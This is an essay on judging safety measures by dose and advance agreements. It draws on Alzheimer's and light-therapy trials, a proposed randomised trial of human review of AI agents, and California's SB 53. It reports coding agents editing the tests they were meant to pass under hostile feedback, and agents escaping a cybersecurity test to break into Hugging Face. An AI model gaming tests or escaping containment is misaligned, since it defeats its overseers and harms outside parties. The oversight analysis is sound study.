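Biogen's drug aducanumab removes plaque. The company tested it in two nearly identical trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which randomly assigned people with early Alzheimer's to a placebo, a low dose or a high dose. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that carriers of a gene variant called ApoE4 at first got smaller doses than other patients because of concerns about side effects in the brain. Biogen later raised their doses to match.

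In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis predicted that the drug would fail. Six months later the company announced that the prediction was wrong and that the high dose had worked in one of them, EMERGE. On an 18-point scale of impairment, patients on the high dose had worsened by 1.35 points, 22 per cent less than the 1.74 points for those on placebo. But *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* notes that in the other trial, ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

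Biogen's researchers suggested that the changes to the dosing rules might explain the conflict, because EMERGE enrolled more of its patients late enough to benefit from them. *Disease-modifying treatments in Alzheimer’s disease* reports that 29 per cent of patients reached full dosing in EMERGE and 22 per cent in ENGAGE. These figures allow a rough check. If only fully dosed patients benefited, and they benefited equally in both trials, the high dose in ENGAGE should have shown this benefit:

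0.39 × 22 / 29 ≈ 0.30 points

ENGAGE showed no benefit, so on this assumption the difference in dosing explains less than a quarter of the gap between the trials. Each fully dosed patient in EMERGE would also have had to benefit by about 1.3 points, three quarters of the decline on placebo. Chance might explain the rest of the gap by hiding a benefit in ENGAGE, but it could also have created the apparent benefit in EMERGE.

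*FDA-Approved Passive Immunization Treatments Against Aβ in Alzheimer’s Disease* objects that Biogen relied on analyses it chose after seeing the results, which can suggest a hypothesis but can't confirm it. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed that the results did not prove an effect on the disease. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2021, based on its effect on plaque. A new trial with everyone on the full dose from the start was the obvious way to settle the dispute. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024, before the follow-up trial that the FDA required could show whether it worked.

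### Brighter rooms for winter depression

Mowshowitz complained that doctors had not tried much brighter lamps for winter depression. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2021) tested them in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. They were inspired by a book in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses the idea. They randomly assigned 62 patients to one of two four-week treatments. Thirty hung strings of powerful bulbs in a room at home, and the other 32 sat in front of a standard light box each morning. Whether the bright rooms gave a higher dose depends on the unit used to measure it.

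| Measure of dose | Bright room | Light box |
|---|---|---|
| Light emitted (lumens) | 72,000 to 102,240 | 850 to 1,530 |
| Brightness at the eye (lux) | 1,433 to 1,829 on average | 10,000 |
| Hours a day | 6.75 | 0.6 |
| Brightness × hours | about 9,700 to 12,300 | 6,000 |

The bulbs emitted at least 47 times as much light as the boxes, but they hung much further from the patients' eyes, so the light reaching the eye was less than a fifth as bright. Over a whole day, patients in the bright rooms got up to twice as much light as those who used the boxes. A critic who calls the trial's dose huge and a defender who calls it small can therefore both be right, depending on which measure they use.

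Symptoms improved by 11.6 points in the bright rooms and 13.2 with the light boxes. The spread of the scores gives an interval for the difference from about 6 points worse in the bright rooms to 3 points better, so the trial could easily have missed a useful advantage. Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledged this and called the trial a proof of concept.

They also found that patients whose rooms were brighter at eye level improved more, and concluded that still more light would probably help. But nobody assigned the brightness within this group; it depended on room size and where patients hung the bulbs. In an older trial, *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, however, Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011) found 750 lux of bluish light as effective as 10,000 lux of ordinary bright light. They had suspected that bright lamps saturate the light-sensitive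 cells in the eye. If so, extra brightness would not help, at least with bluish light.

The researchers who ran the trial don't seem to have changed their minds, and it gave them little reason to. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, have since proposed a trial of another kind of bright room. Supporters haven't named a brightness, measured at the eye, at which they would agree that more light is not the answer.

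### Agreeing the terms

A safety team and its critics can settle such questions before they start. Take a company whose AI agents handle refunds, bookings and accounts for 750 business customers. Reviewers read some of each agent's completed work, look for unauthorised actions, and change the agent's instructions or permissions to prevent more of them. The safety director thinks that reviewers have too little time. The finance director thinks that the reviews achieve nothing. They might sign an agreement like this one:

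| Term | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Dose | 1, 4 or 16 hours of review per customer per month, assigned at random for six months |
| Delivery | Reviewers log at least 80 per cent of the assigned hours, and the company makes most of the changes they request |
| Outcome | Unauthorised actions in a fixed random sample of each agent's work, counted by auditors who don't know the hours |
| Smallest effect worth having | One fewer per customer, from an expected four |
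| Sufficient dose | 16 hours |
| Date | Results on 1 September 2027 |
| Concessions | The safety director stops asking for more hours if the results rule out a reduction of one; the finance director pays for 16 hours if they rule out no reduction |

The separate audit matters because reviewers with 16 hours will find more unauthorised actions than reviewers with one, even if fewer occur. Under the delivery term, a trial doesn't count as a test of reviewing if management fails to provide the agreed hours, so nobody has to concede and the trial runs once more. If management fails again, the safety director should stop asking for hours that the company can't deliver.

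If the count varies between customers with a standard deviation of four, the number of customers needed at each level for 80 per cent power is:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 250

That uses all 750 customers. The reviews would take 31,500 hours, or about 40 full-time reviewers for six months. The 95 per cent interval would extend about 0.7 either side of the estimate. So the safety director concedes if 16 hours reduce the count by less than 0.3 compared with one hour, and the finance director concedes if they reduce it by more than 0.7. If the reviews do nothing, the safety director has an 80 per cent chance of conceding, and the finance director has the same chance if they prevent one action per customer. If the reduction is between 0.3 and 0.7, neither director concedes, so they should agree in advance who would then pay for what.

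If the averages come out at 4.0 with one hour, 3.9 with four and 2.6 with 16, the safety director was right and the money should go to longer reviews. But if the company had tested only one hour against four, it would have found a reduction of 0.1, with an interval that rules out a reduction of one, and might have cancelled the reviews. The highest level tested should therefore be the one that the defender calls sufficient, even if the company could not afford it for everyone. If the averages are instead 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8, the safety director has lost the argument under a rule they signed and can't reply that 16 hours were too few, though they can still propose a different measure.

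Spillovers could ruin this trial, because a flaw that engineers repair for all customers disappears from every group. The company should limit the trial to changes that affect a single customer's agent and log shared repairs separately. The trial then won't measure the value of those repairs, so the safety director should agree beforehand that they are not the main reason for reviewing.

### Randomising single reviews

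Researchers have already randomised review on a smaller scale. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) let AI agents work through simulated tasks, such as helping a shop's customers with their orders. Each time an agent proposed to use a tool, for instance to cancel an order, they randomised whether the action went through at once or was reviewed first. One run of a task can contain many of these random assignments, so a fairly small number of runs yields a lot of evidence. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

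Reviews improved success for several kinds of order handling. In a second set of tasks, their effect varied with the agent and the abilities the task required. Sawarni and colleagues also randomised a harmful intervention, giving coding agents hostile feedback after a failed attempt. This made the agents more likely to edit the tests they were supposed to pass in some situations, including when they had nearly finished and the tests contradicted each other. A company could use results like these to decide where to spend its review hours.

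For questions about dose, the most useful part of the paper is the distinction between the effect of one review and the effect of a policy. The value of a policy is:

policy gain = average outcome when reviewing every action of a given kind − average outcome when reviewing none

The effect of full review need not equal the sum of the effects of single reviews. If either of two reviews would catch the same mistake, each would prevent the failure on its own, but together they prevent only one failure. Multiplying the benefit of one review by the number of actions would then overstate the benefit of full review.

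Deciding each review by coin toss also produces little direct evidence about high doses. In a run with ten proposed actions, the chance that all ten get a review is 1 in 1,024, so estimates for full review rely on a statistical model. A company that wants to measure full review should assign some whole runs to it. The experiments used benchmarks rather than real customers, so they show that the design is workable but not how much review a business needs.

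*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out what such trials should report. It covers trials that give people access to AI, like the one with novice biologists, but most of its advice also applies to trials of safety measures. Researchers should keep the model version fixed, check whether participants followed their assignment, watch for effects that spread between groups, and report the size of an effect with its interval. Changing the model halfway through the review trial would be as much of a problem as the change of dose in A4.

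The guidelines also recommend a significance threshold of 0.5 per cent for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5 per cent. The review trial would then need about 425 customers at each level to keep its 80 per cent power. The stricter threshold makes a useless measure less likely to appear effective, but if the number of customers is fixed, the trial is also more likely to miss a useful one.

### Objections to waiting for a test

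Companies that want to avoid regulation can always ask for more evidence. Stephen Casper, who worked on the Belfer Center's study of evaluations, made this point with David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study, and that tobacco and fossil fuel companies demanded certainty to delay action. AI companies also control much of the evidence. The paper argues that the first aim of regulation should be to produce evidence, and lists 15 goals that would help.

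The history supports their point about delay, but stalling by a measure's opponents doesn't prove that the measure works. An advance agreement can deal with delay by stating which measure applies until the results arrive. If the stronger measure stays in force during the test, its opponents gain nothing by dragging the test out. The two sides can also choose which mistake to guard against. If missing a useful safeguard is much worse than paying for a useless one, they could accept a 20 per cent chance of a false positive in return for 95 per cent power. In the review trial, that would require only about 9 per cent more customers than the usual standard.

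Another objection is that random assignment withholds protection from some people. This objection is strongest when there is already good reason to think the larger dose works and the company could give it to everyone. In the review trial, nobody gets less than the present hour, and a company without enough reviewers for 750 customers has to ration them somehow. It can give 16 hours to the few customers with the most dangerous uses, such as those whose agents control medical equipment, and randomise the rest, though the trial will then provide no evidence about the dangerous uses. The company should also decide beforehand what early result would end the trial. Stopping early has its own risks, even with such a rule. Biogen had one and stopped two trials on a prediction it later withdrew.

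Researchers can't use catastrophes as the outcome of a trial, so they have to count something milder and more common as a proxy. The Alzheimer's trials show how that can mislead. Solanezumab slowed the growth of amyloid but did nothing for memory. Similarly, a company might halve unauthorised refunds without making its agents any less likely to attack another company's servers. The two sides should use more than one proxy and write down why they expect each to rise and fall with the harm they fear. A failure on a proxy can be more informative than a success. If 16 hours of review don't even prevent unauthorised refunds, it is hard to believe they would stop an agent that was trying to hide its actions.

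Some measures are worth buying before anyone can prove that they work. Imagine a shutdown system that costs $20 million a year and has a 5 per cent chance of working. If it works, it halves a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. Its expected benefit is:

0.05 × 0.5 × 0.001 × $1 trillion = $25 million a year

The system is worth its price even though it will probably fail, but that conclusion depends on the 5 per cent estimate. If a $1 million drill lowered the estimate to 3 per cent, the benefit would fall to $15 million, less than the $20 million price, and the company should stop paying. With stakes this high, nearly any safeguard passes the calculation, so the company also has to compare the system with other ways of spending $20 million. This argument justifies buying a measure before there is proof that it works, but it doesn't justify refusing to test it.

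### SB 53 as a source of evidence

California has tried to regulate and gather evidence at the same time. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had outlined a few months earlier. Developers choose their own safety practices, but large ones must publish them. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standard for these disclosures. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

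Before the law took effect, a Stanford group found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents (CalMatters, 2025), so the reporting duty could have added a good deal of information. The duty to publish safety practices probably added less, since Brookings notes that much of the law writes into law what large companies already claimed to do.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mission Local, a state official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, which covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations. The law also did not cover other cases at Anthropic and Meta, or an incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack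 from OpenAI and from investigators OpenAI chose to admit, who agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

A low number of reports under SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that few dangerous incidents occur. The reports are also exempt from public records requests, so outside researchers will depend on the anonymised summaries that the state must publish from 2027.

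The law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, argues that the dose was too small. He believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. That bill would also have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener proposed this larger dose two years before the attack, so he did not invent the argument afterwards. But he claims that the state would have received a report, and nobody has evidence on whether audits would have prevented the attack.

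A Carnegie Endowment review, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), takes stock a year after SB 53 passed. It says risks that were hypothetical in 2025 are now documented, and that governments face an evidence dilemma, because acting early may entrench rules that don't work while waiting may leave people exposed. It calls the law a critical first step and says California must strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The review's summary doesn't give figures for how many reports the state received or describe what officials did with them. Three of its writers, Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also worked on the report that proposed the approach, so they have a stake in how it is judged.

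Eight days later Newsom proposed a much larger dose. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends mandatory standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers, and authority to cap AI that designs its own successors. If California adopts all of these at once and incidents then fall, nobody will be able to tell which measures helped. Wider reporting will also raise the number of recorded incidents, even if AI becomes safer.

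Legislators could make the package easier to judge by introducing its parts at different times and writing down what each should achieve. Reporting is the easiest part to start with. The state could list every serious incident that journalists, victims or whistleblowers reveal, and check how many the developer had already reported. Under SB 53, developers had reported none of the cases that Mission Local describes. Supporters of wider reporting might set a target of four in five such incidents by the end of 2028, and opponents might agree to keep the duty if developers reach it. If developers fall well short, the state should find out whether they broke the rule or the rule didn't cover the missing incidents before asking for a stronger one.
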